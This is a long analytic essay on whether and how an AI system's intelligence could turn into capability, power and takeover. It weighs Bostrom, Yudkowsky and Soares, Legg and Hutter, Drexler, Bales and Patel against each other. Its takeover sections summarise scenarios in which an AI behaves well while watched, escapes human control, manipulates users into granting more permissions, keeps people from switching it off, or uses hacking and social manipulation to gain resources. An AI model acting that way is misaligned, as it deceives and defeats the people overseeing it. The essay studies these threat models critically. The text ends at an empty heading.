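# Intelligence, Capability and Power in Arguments about AI Risk

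## What intelligence, capability and power mean here

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could come to control the world against human wishes. Their arguments tend to move from a system's intelligence (how well it thinks) to its capability (how well it performs tasks) to its power (how much it controls). A system can have a lot of one and very little of another, although the words overlap in everyday speech and the three often go together in people. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover concerns what it takes to get from one to the next.

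Suppose three organizations run the same AI model. A research group uses it to answer questions on a laptop with no network connection. A manufacturing company has it run purchasing and gives it a budget, logins for suppliers' websites and permission to place orders. A government ministry requires its approval for every contract and lets no official overrule it. The model reasons equally well in all three places, but what it can get done and what it controls differ.

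### Ability, capability and access

Cognitive ability is how well a system reasons, learns, predicts and plans, regardless of what people allow or equip it to do. Many writers call this intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and expressly excludes broader notions like "achieving objectives". Other writers define intelligence partly as achieving goals, sometimes formally. The laptop model and the ministry model are equally intelligent if intelligence means cognitive ability, but if it means success in reaching goals, the ministry model may be more intelligent, and only because someone gave it a veto.

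Capability is competence at a stated kind of task, such as writing software or running a shop, under stated conditions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids the term "intelligence" because it lacks an agreed definition, and uses "capability" to mean what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin hold that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that makes no effort on a test scores badly under the protocol but may still have the capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense.

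Neither definition is enough to determine whether the laptop model can run a company's purchasing, because the answer depends on the conditions. From the laptop alone it would fail, since it cannot place an order. With the company's logins it would succeed. For risk, the conditions that matter are usually those of the actual deployment, and a system's usable capability is what it can do under those conditions.

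Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, warns against equating intelligence as the capacity to learn with intelligence as competence. A very able model newly deployed in a purchasing department still needs time to learn which suppliers deliver late.

Access covers the tools, accounts, money, networks and machines that a system can in fact use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, break it into parts:

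- **Deployment context** is the intended use together with the environment in which the system runs.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the environment offers, such as the supplier logins.
- **Permissions** are authorizations to use those affordances, such as a spending limit.

All of these lie outside the model, and the deployer (the person or organization that puts the system to work) normally sets them, but they can change. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate badly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions. They also consider a situation dangerous if a system could acquire enough access by itself, even if it has not done so yet. A list of what a system can reach today may therefore understate what it could reach later.

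### Power and authority

Power here means control over resources and outcomes that lets its holder achieve a wide range of goals from its actual position in the world. This is close to the working definition in the literature on AI takeover. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, takes that definition from Carlsmith, for whom power is roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Money is the standard example, and technologies with many uses, such as computing and energy generation, are others.

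Carlsmith's own wording adds "in a given environment", which matters because the same thing can give an agent power in one environment and not in another. He describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned strategies that depended on getting control of the blocks and ramps. A ramp was a source of power in that world but would have been useless to the agents anywhere else. Similarly, the ministry's veto gives it a great deal of power while contractors and courts respect the ministry's procedures, and very little once they stop.

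Under this definition, the claim that most goals are easier to reach with power adds little, since Carlsmith grants that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". It is more informative to ask which concrete things would count as power for a particular system in its position, and what the system would have to do to get them.

Power to achieve things is different from power over people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the first idea to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as the present means to some future good. For the second, it gives Robert Dahl's formula: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The company's budget is mostly power to achieve things, because it can buy steel, while the ministry's veto is power over suppliers, because they will rewrite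 their bids to get past it. A model that approves every contract still has this power, since on Steven Lukes's later view power is a potential that its holder may never use. Bales reads Carlsmith's definition as one of power to achieve things, and points out that one party can gain such power without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich while patients gain years of healthy life. Power over people doesn't always harm them either. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honorable basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their good.

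Bales gives two reasons why an AI system's search for power to achieve things could turn into a search for power over people. The system might find human labor useful, and it might want to stop people from switching it off or building a competitor. However, this further step needs its own support.

Authority is power that rests on other people accepting someone's right to decide. Hannah Arendt distinguished sharply between power and authority, but this report treats authority as one form of power, as does *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which lists economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. The purchasing model has a little economic power. The laptop model has a trace of epistemic power (the kind that comes from knowledge and information) if the researchers act on its output. The ministry model has authority, which is more than a permission an engineer can grant by changing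 a setting, because it lasts only as long as officials, contractors and judges go along with the model's decisions.

### From optimization to takeover

Many risk arguments use some version of the following chain, though few authors set out every link:

**optimization → cognitive ability → capability → power → takeover**

Optimization means steering events toward outcomes that rank high on some goal. Takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. None of the inferences from intelligence to capability, from capability to power, or from power to takeover holds without further assumptions.

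- *Optimization to cognitive ability:* the goal must be one that general reasoning helps to reach, and the process must run long enough to find that out.
- *Cognitive ability to capability:* the system needs access to the tools and information for the task, and time to learn it.
- *Capability to power:* the system must get lasting control of resources or the cooperation of people who have them, and competitors must be unable to match or block it.
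- *Power to takeover:* the system must have goals that call for control on a very large scale, and human resistance must fail.

Developers optimize a model when they train it, and the trained model may then optimize something itself, such as a company's costs. Neither kind of optimization guarantees broad cognitive ability, which depends a good deal on what developers train for. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses are optimized for copying themselves but lack the relevant kind of intelligence. Drexler argues that heavy optimization for a bounded task can even strip a system of broader knowledge, since a world-beating Go program need not "know" that it is playing a game. But Carlsmith thinks that training on a task that does not look like planning, such as predicting text, could produce a system that plans internally, if planning is useful enough for the task.

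Drexler's most useful contribution on how capability leads to power is his distinction between "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, and "superpowers". Superpowers, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014), cover areas such as hacking, strategy and technology development. An agent has one only if its capabilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilization combined. If every supplier negotiates through a model as good as the company's, the company may have a supercapability in bargaining and still get no better price than before. Carlsmith similarly writes that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on both the system's absolute capability and the opposition it meets, which by then may have advanced AI of its own.

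A lopsided situation could still arise. Drexler allows that applying AI to AI research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the runner-up, and that such a gap could be decisive. But his distinction means that we can't infer the advantage from the capability alone.

Carlsmith's term "advanced capability" needs care for the same reason. He defines it as outperforming the best humans at tasks, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion, that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. The definition therefore depends on which tasks grant power now, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this can change as society and technology change.

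As for the last arrow, having some power is different from seeking control of the world (power-seeking, in the literature), and seeking control is different from gaining it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) separates claims that are often treated as one. One is that power would help agents with many different goals, and another is that many agents would pursue it. A much stronger claim is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

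I think the objection is decisive against anyone who infers takeover simply from the usefulness of power.

It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that some deployed systems behave this way. Carlsmith argues separately that systems with faulty objectives will be hard to avoid, though Thorstad disputes that argument too.

Bales adds conditions that are more practical. The systems would need goals that cover long periods and large scales. Controlling civilization would do little to help a purchasing model keep a factory stocked this quarter, but it might help a model whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever. Force would also have to work better than trade. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, including from AI systems still under human control, and might achieve its goals better through trade. Bales finds the existing arguments on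 these points speculative and regards the matter as unsettled.

Disempowerment means that humans lose most of their control over the future. It is broader than takeover, because people could also hand over control gradually. Bales distinguishes domination (illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people losing the means to build a good life) and disenfranchisement (humanity losing its influence over the shape of civilization). These need not occur together. For example, people might live well on Earth while AI systems decided what happened in the rest of the galaxy, which would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

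### One system, many copies or a whole sector

How much power "AI" has depends on whether the word refers to one system or many. A model that does one company's purchasing controls one budget. If ten thousand companies each used a copy, the copies together might place a large share of the world's steel orders, though no copy could spend another's money. Because they share their training, they might all drop the same supplier in the same week and ruin it without planning to. If they could coordinate, they would have something closer to the power of a single large buyer.

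Takeover arguments do not require a single dominant system. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals might together take resources that people need, much as locusts strip a field.

Whether many AI systems add up to one power depends heavily on how well they coordinate. Carlsmith thinks copies of a system may be able to share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent collusion by using systems with different knowledge and roles and having them compete to find flaws in one another's work. This approach relies on diversity, so it is harder to apply to ten thousand copies of one model. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, an update four years after his report, Drexler replies in effect that developers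 can diversify a model through further training and prompting, and need not give it persistent memory or let its copies communicate. He also argues that intelligence need not belong to a persistent entity, since a collection of AI services can do the work.

*The Digital Gorilla* instead treats AI as a whole as a societal actor alongside the state, enterprises and people. For one model to hold a superpower in Bostrom's sense, it must outdo everyone else, including every other AI system, while the sector as a whole would only have to outdo unaided humans, which is much easier. But the sector has no single goal, and many of its systems work for people who are competing with each other, so evidence that AI as a whole controls a great deal is not evidence that any AI system is in a position to take over.

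## The view that power follows from intelligence

The best-known argument that a highly intelligent AI system would gain power, even if it started from a weak position, comes from Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* presents the basic intuition behind this argument. It ranks the brain, three pounds of wet grey tissue, among the most powerful things in the known universe, and contrasts it with the teeth, claws and venom of other animals.

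The intuition that power follows from intelligence draws on several attempts to define intelligence as success in reaching goals, one of them fully mathematical. These definitions separate intelligence from power more than one might expect. They don't imply that an intelligent system would actually take control, so defenders of that empirical claim need other arguments for it.

### One agent in many environments

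In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula.

In their setup, an agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.

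The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E**

- **π** is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that have computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
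- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of that environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)** is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

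Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 15. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768. An agent that collects half the available reward in the simple environment adds 1/64 to its total, which is 512 times more than an agent adds by collecting all the reward in the complex one. For this reason Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, while the crude program can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere.

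Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. The definition is also hard to turn into a usable test because no program can compute K exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, though Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for very intelligent agents.

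The agent stays the same in every term of the sum, while the environment changes, along with the goal and the starting position. This matters for the question of power because a bank balance belongs to the environment. Suppose one company gives its purchasing model $1,000 to spend and another gives its model $10 million. A fair comparison would test both models with $1,000, with $10 million and in every other case, so neither would score higher for having a rich owner.

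A measure of power, by contrast, holds the agent's position and world fixed and varies the goal. An agent has a lot of power if it could achieve many different goals from its actual position. A program that approves contracts at random would have almost no universal intelligence, but with the ministry's veto it would have a good deal of power. Legg and Hutter leave open whether humans would score much higher on universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, since so much of the human brain specializes in processing human senses. If they would not, humans control most of the Earth despite an unremarkable score.

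Another of their examples shows that the more intelligent choice can turn out worse. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" For the first twelve, a player who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player learns to say yes, but on the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who does. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, whether or not they succeed. An attempt to take over the world would likewise be a single case, and doing well on average across other environments would not guarantee that it succeeded.

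Even so, the formula gives the view some support. Legg and Hutter describe AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Mathematicians have shown that AIXI approaches the best possible performance wherever a general agent can, and Legg and Hutter take such results to prove that "agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful and general". "Powerful" here means that the agent learns to do well in a very wide range of situations, which would be alarming in an opponent. But the guarantee covers long-run performance in environments such as those where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, and an AI system that tries to seize control and fails may not get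 another chance.

### Optimization in bits, and what it costs

Yudkowsky's measure applies to a single result. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts from a list of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them, and counts how many are at least as good as the one the agent got:

**bits of optimization = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)**

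If the agent gets the best of 1,024 outcomes, it has exerted 10 bits of optimization. An outcome in the best millionth takes about 20 bits. Each additional bit means the agent has hit a target half the size. Counting the outcomes treats them as equally likely beforehand, which is seldom realistic. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore adds a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing.

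Bits measure how unlikely a result was, which can be very different from how much it matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. Setting it the right way takes one bit. A commenter on a follow-up post described the task of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbors differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code would do it. Yudkowsky replied that the task would be very hard for a mind that could only try sequences at random, and that human ideas of what is impressive need a more complicated measure. His reply is reasonable for a theory of search, but it also means that one can't infer an agent's control over the world from its bits.

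In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he could not yet see what distinguished this measure from wealth and power, which also help people reach goals they would otherwise be unlikely to reach. Yudkowsky replied that raw optimization is not intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimization across many domains. The resources an agent spends therefore count against its intelligence.

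Suppose a factory can buy steel from 1,024 suppliers, one of which suits it best, and a trial order costs $1,000. One purchasing agent reads the suppliers' delivery records, places trial orders with the five most promising and finds the best supplier for $5,000. Another can't tell the suppliers apart in advance, so it places trial orders with all 1,024 and finds the same supplier for $1,024,000. Both have exerted 10 bits of optimization. Leaving aside the cost of the reading, the first agent got 2 bits for each $1,000 and the second got about 0.01.

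If each agent has $5,000 instead, the careful agent gets the same result as before. The other can try five suppliers at random, and the best of those will typically be around the top sixth of the market, which is worth about 2.6 bits. The million dollars had made up for what this agent could not work out, so anyone who judged by the result without adjusting for cost would have called the two agents equally intelligent.

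Yudkowsky did not have an exact way to adjust a measure of intelligence for the resources a mind uses. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he compares a mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. He thinks the second is probably better designed, even though the ratio is the same. Forty more bits mean hitting a target about a trillion times smaller, and doubling the length of a random search would not come close to achieving that. He admits that dividing by total resources is "handwaving" and says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. A partial ordering is enough for what he most wants from the definition, which is to avoid rating natural selection as intelligent as human engineers. Evolution produced impressive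 organisms, but it had 3.85 billion years and a vast number of experiments.

Legg and Hutter would leave the resources an agent uses out of the measure of its intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. This fits how people ordinarily use the word. But Legg and Hutter can ignore resources because their agents all face the same environments, whereas Yudkowsky wants to judge agents by what they achieve in a world where some start with far more resources than others.

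Comparing models at equal resources also works better than dividing success by resources spent when power doesn't get used up. The purchasing model's budget shrinks as it spends, but the ministry model keeps its veto however often it uses it. Dividing by resources spent would therefore make the ministry model look highly intelligent. Giving another model the same veto and comparing the results would show how much of the ministry model's success came from the veto.

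A definition like this makes the view harder to defend. If intelligence is what remains after allowing for resources, then having more resources doesn't make a system more intelligent. Someone who expects an intelligent system to end up with most of the resources therefore has to explain how it would get them.

### Bostrom's route from skill to control

Bostrom offers such an explanation in *Superintelligence*, based on what he calls cognitive superpowers, the areas in which a system would outdo the rest of civilization combined. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six and describes what a system could use each for. The last column of the table below adds what the system would need from its surroundings.

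| Superpower | Use in gaining control | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Computers and access to its own design |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Information about the opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | A way to communicate with people |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | A connection to the target systems |
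| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest | Customers and a way to hold money |

Bostrom doesn't assume that a system would start with all six. A system that was very good at AI research but had poor social skills could improve them. Money from a profitable business could pay for laboratories, and a successful hacker could steal the computers it needed for more research. So a test that found a system harmless in five areas would give limited reassurance if the system excelled in the sixth and could use it to acquire the others.

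The guide also describes how a takeover might unfold. Researchers build an early system that helps to improve itself, and eventually the system does most of the improving. This is the self-improvement argument, which needs separate support. The system then makes a long-term plan, behaves well while people are watching and escapes their control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps by killing the people who could resist.

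For a takeover to succeed, the system would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether the leading project gets one depends on the size of its lead and on how fast AI is improving at the time. If a project is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI takes three weeks to go from human level to far beyond it, the project will finish before the rival starts. If the same progress takes ten years, the rival will stay close behind throughout. Bostrom's case is therefore strongest if progress is very fast near human level.

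Superpowers are relative to everyone else's abilities, so a system that has one is already much of the way to control. A system with a network connection that could out-hack the rest of civilization combined could take a great deal that people would not give it. The earlier step is doubtful, because a system that is merely very able would have to pull ahead while other people and AI systems were trying to keep up.

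Bostrom also asks how much ability an agent would need to control the accessible universe, and finds that humanity's present intelligence would be enough. But he assumes that the agent is a "wise singleton", meaning that it is patient, careful about existential risks and unopposed. His answer therefore leaves out the main obstacle a real AI system would face, which is resistance from others.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed a different part of the argument in his review of the book. Bostrom suggests that a comparatively small improvement in the brain gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that much larger improvements in earlier animals brought no such gain, so a large increase in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large increase in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with our relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow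 if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. The objection shows that we can't infer how much power an AI would have from the size of the cognitive gap, though it doesn't show that superintelligent AI would be weak.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence by the work it does, just as a physicist might describe an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, divides that work into predicting what will happen and steering events toward an outcome.

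Trainers can score an AI's predictions objectively. Suppose an AI believes there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue. If they reward it in proportion to the probability it assigned to the right answer, it does best by claiming 100 percent, which earns 0.8 on average, while the honest answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they use the logarithm of the probability instead, the honest answer earns the most on average. Two good predictors with the same information will therefore tend to agree, because both are getting closer to the same facts.

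Steering has no such common endpoint, since two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result in decision theory. Roughly, according to the theorem, an agent either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. The theorem does not specify what the utility function should contain. More training can improve a system's predictions without making its goals any better for people.

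They also doubt that anyone could get the benefits of prediction without the dangers of steering. Good predictions about the physical world often require experiments, and someone building an apparatus who finds that the magnets are too weak has to change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples show that intelligence in this sense can come with little power. The stock market forecasts short-term share prices better than almost any individual, but it does not want or control anything. Stockfish, a chess program, can checkmate a human opponent whatever the opponent does, "short of turning Stockfish off". No amount of chess skill can overcome the power of the person at the computer to turn it off. They would answer that these systems are narrow and that their argument concerns general ones. A general system could model the person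 at the computer too, and might find a way to keep that person from reaching the switch.

They give a similar answer to people who point out that politicians and pop stars have more influence than the best mathematicians. *Isn't intelligence overrated?* defines intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice, including charisma and a soldier's aim. This answers the objection, because persuasion now counts as part of intelligence. But even a very charismatic orator needs a crowd, and a politician needs an office that other people recognize, and both of these are outside the brain.

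### Winning with fewer pieces

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to illustrate how intelligence might overcome a lack of resources. Most people would lose to the former world champion Magnus Carlsen even if he started without one of his rooks, and the greater the difference in skill, the more pieces the stronger player could give up and still have an even game. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent AI system could start with far fewer resources than humanity and still win.

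They add an idea they call relative efficiency. Carlsen is efficient relative to an amateur if the amateur can't predict any of his mistakes. He may still make mistakes, and Stockfish may punish them, but when one of his moves looks bad to the amateur, the amateur should suspect that it is good. The same applies to plans for controlling a superintelligent system. If a plan works only because the system overlooks something its designers can see, it probably won't work. This is a strong argument against overconfidence in such plans. It applies less to plans that would hold even if the system understood them perfectly, such as keeping it away from equipment it would need.

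Another objection is that an AI system would have no hands. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the internet is closely connected to the physical world. A system could get money and pay people to act for it, or steal secrets and blackmail them. It could gain leverage by hacking the computers that run critical infrastructure, and later it could control machinery and robots directly. As evidence that this has begun, they cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. After it posted a request for funds to hire a server, donations from its audience left it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

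The reply defeats the simplest version of the objection. Many people get things done in the physical world using only a keyboard, and a system that can hire people can have them do physical work. Truth Terminal is weaker evidence than it may seem, however. Somebody gave the model its account, and the donors willingly gave money to something they found entertaining. Raising $50 million this way is very different from keeping control of money that its owners, the police and the banks want back.

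The claim about power is that a system that can do more with the same resources would go on to obtain enough resources to defeat people who began with far more. This is an empirical claim, and it does not follow from either Υ or efficiency in bits. Supporting it requires knowing what resources a particular system can reach at the start, how quickly it could use them to gain more (some things take experiments and time however good the planner is), and how well people and other AI systems would respond.

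Chess shows why the starting position matters. Carlsen can beat an amateur even if he starts without a rook, but he can't win with only a king, because a lone king cannot deliver checkmate. The laptop model with no network connection is close to that position as long as its users don't act on its answers. A system that runs the purchasing for ten thousand companies has many more ways to affect the world.

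Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity's defeat by a superintelligence is as easy to predict as Stockfish's victory over a human, and that neither prediction requires knowing the winning moves. This is a fair answer to the demand for a detailed takeover plan, since a plan that humans could write down in advance would probably be worse than the one the system used. But our confidence in Stockfish comes from a huge number of games that began with equal pieces and fixed rules. We have no such record for a contest over control of the world, in which humans would start with nearly all the resources and could change some of the rules.

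## The view that this definition of intelligence already contains power

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then anyone who has achieved enormous goals would seem to be enormously intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

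The conclusion about Stalin depends on dropping part of the definition. Legg and Hutter's version adds up an agent's results in many environments, and Stalin's career took place in only one. Scoring him properly would require knowing how he would have done as a dairy farmer in Denmark, or in a Russia with no Bolshevik party to rise through. One of Patel's readers made a similar point about luck, arguing that history happened only once and that a few accidents could have put some other driven person in charge of the Soviet Union.

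So the careful definition doesn't contain power. But nobody can observe how the same person would do in many different settings. People instead judge intelligence by what someone achieved, which depends heavily on that person's position.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Patel also considers a narrower definition, roughly skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. Stalin no longer ranks highest under this definition, but intelligence is no longer linked to power either. Patel writes that "the physicists are not running the world." He suspects that extreme power is even less related to this kind of intelligence than to height, though he gives no figures.

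Either definition is a problem for the argument that AI will gain power because it is becoming more intelligent. On the broad definition, intelligence includes the ability to win elections, run companies and keep allies loyal. Mathematics and programming are a small part of that, so even enormous progress in them is weak evidence that a system is becoming more intelligent overall. On the narrow definition, AI is clearly becoming more intelligent, but this doesn't tell us whether it will gain power.

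*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) supports the critics' point about the broad definition. It still defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but rejects a single scale from less to more intelligent. An AI system can be superhuman in one domain and worse than people in another, and even within one domain it may combine great insight with errors that few humans would make. If so, a system's results in mathematics are weak evidence of how it would do in politics.

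One reply is that abilities tend to be correlated. They are in people, and to some extent in language models, since the same training improves a model at many tasks at once. This answers the dilemma, because progress in mathematics would then be evidence of progress elsewhere. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the correlation extends, and it may not extend from writing proofs to winning the trust of an army.

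Programming skill also matters in its own right, not only as a sample of general ability. Hacking and AI research, both on Bostrom's list of superpowers, consist largely of programming. Someone worried about AI hackers can therefore argue directly from a system's programming skill to what it could steal, without settling what intelligence is. This argument avoids the dilemma, but it leaves open whether the system could beat the people and AI systems defending the targets.

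Other replies need further assumptions. One reader asked Patel whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader was arguing that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if charisma, ambition and a taste for risk matter too. Other readers thought that a more intelligent Trump would have been worse at getting power, or would never have wanted to be president. The 70-IQ example is fairly convincing, but it shows only that a president needs some minimum of intelligence. To conclude that an AI would be powerful, one must also assume that more intelligence keeps helping far above that minimum, and that the system has or can get the other inputs.

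Another reader pointed out that Patel was comparing humans with humans, when the gap between humans and a superintelligent AI might be more like the gap between humans and lions. This is a good objection to his evidence. People's abilities vary within a fairly narrow range, so luck, looks and family connections can easily matter more than intelligence in deciding who rules, but they might not outweigh a much larger difference in intelligence. Still, the objection only removes a reason to doubt that intelligence brings power, without giving a reason to believe it.

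### Authority, trust and automated firms

Patel thinks that games like Go and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, give people the wrong idea of power, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, he argues, power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority.

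Trump's career supports this. He had much less power in 2022, when he was out of office, than in 2018, and a change in his intelligence is not a plausible explanation. But he then won back the presidency, which took political skill, and some people are much better than others at getting authority.

An AI system might also be good at politics. In a comment on Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), Vadim Kosoy imagined one with enough charisma and political skill to become a world leader, or even an object of religious devotion. One of Patel's readers wrote that an AI candidate, unlike a human opponent, could talk individually with every voter.

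Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he says developers currently improve AI by training it on particular economically valuable tasks, such as coding, and he doesn't think that kind of improvement is strongly correlated with power. Treating persuasion as a skill therefore answers the dilemma only if there is evidence about persuasion itself. A model that persuades voters better than any human campaigner would be a reason for concern, whatever its score in mathematics. Even then, it would need a constitution that let it hold office, or a human willing to hold office on its behalf.

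Another reader thought that Patel had the correlation wrong, because the institutions that make AI systems more capable also deploy them in the economy, the media, research and defense. Unlike a brilliant person, who can remain powerless, a brilliant model will probably have customers. On this view, progress in coding does predict that AI will have more influence, because it gives companies a reason to hand over more work. This is the most plausible of the replies that add a premise, but the premise is about what deployers will do, and they may hold some or all of the resulting power.

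Patel's other main claim is that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. He cites Garett Jones, who has written that individual IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while national IQ is strongly correlated with how nations fare. Patel explains that intelligence has spillover effects, since smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

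One reader saw little difference between the two, arguing that Amazon outcompetes other companies because the organization thinks very hard about its supply chain, its stock and where to buy land. That explains only part of its success, since Amazon also owns its warehouses and can go to court if a supplier breaks a contract. A group of people who thought just as hard but had no property or legal standing would achieve little. An automated firm would start with both, which makes Patel's picture less reassuring than it may sound. Another reader suggested that a firm might be one of the easiest places for a superintelligent system to gain power unchecked.

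Several readers accepted that power comes from groups but replied that an AI system is already a group, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model and the copies can share what they learn. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, added that humans have to pool their skills because nobody has all of them. In the commenter's examples, a great physicist may be hopeless at politics, and Trump has little sense of what physics and technology could do with the labor he commands. One model could understand both physics and politics, and its copies could all work toward the same goals.

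This is a serious problem for Patel's account, because a system that supplies its own workers needs fewer people to trust it. But a president's collaborators include soldiers, judges and tax officials, who already control things. A thousand more copies of the laptop model would add a lot of thinking but no control over anything outside the laptops. The reply works only if the copies have enough computers, share goals, and can reach something worth controlling.

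Sotala describes how AI systems might come to depend less on human cooperation. At first they might do best by trading with people, who know many things the systems don't and make many things they can't. But to a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, an hour of human work would feel like a month and a half of waiting, so it would rather hire another AI. As AI systems multiplied, they might end up trading only with each other. Sotala notes that the speed advantage applies only to purely mental tasks, and that an AI that wanted something manufactured might as well order it from humans.

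### Betterness, tools and omnipotence

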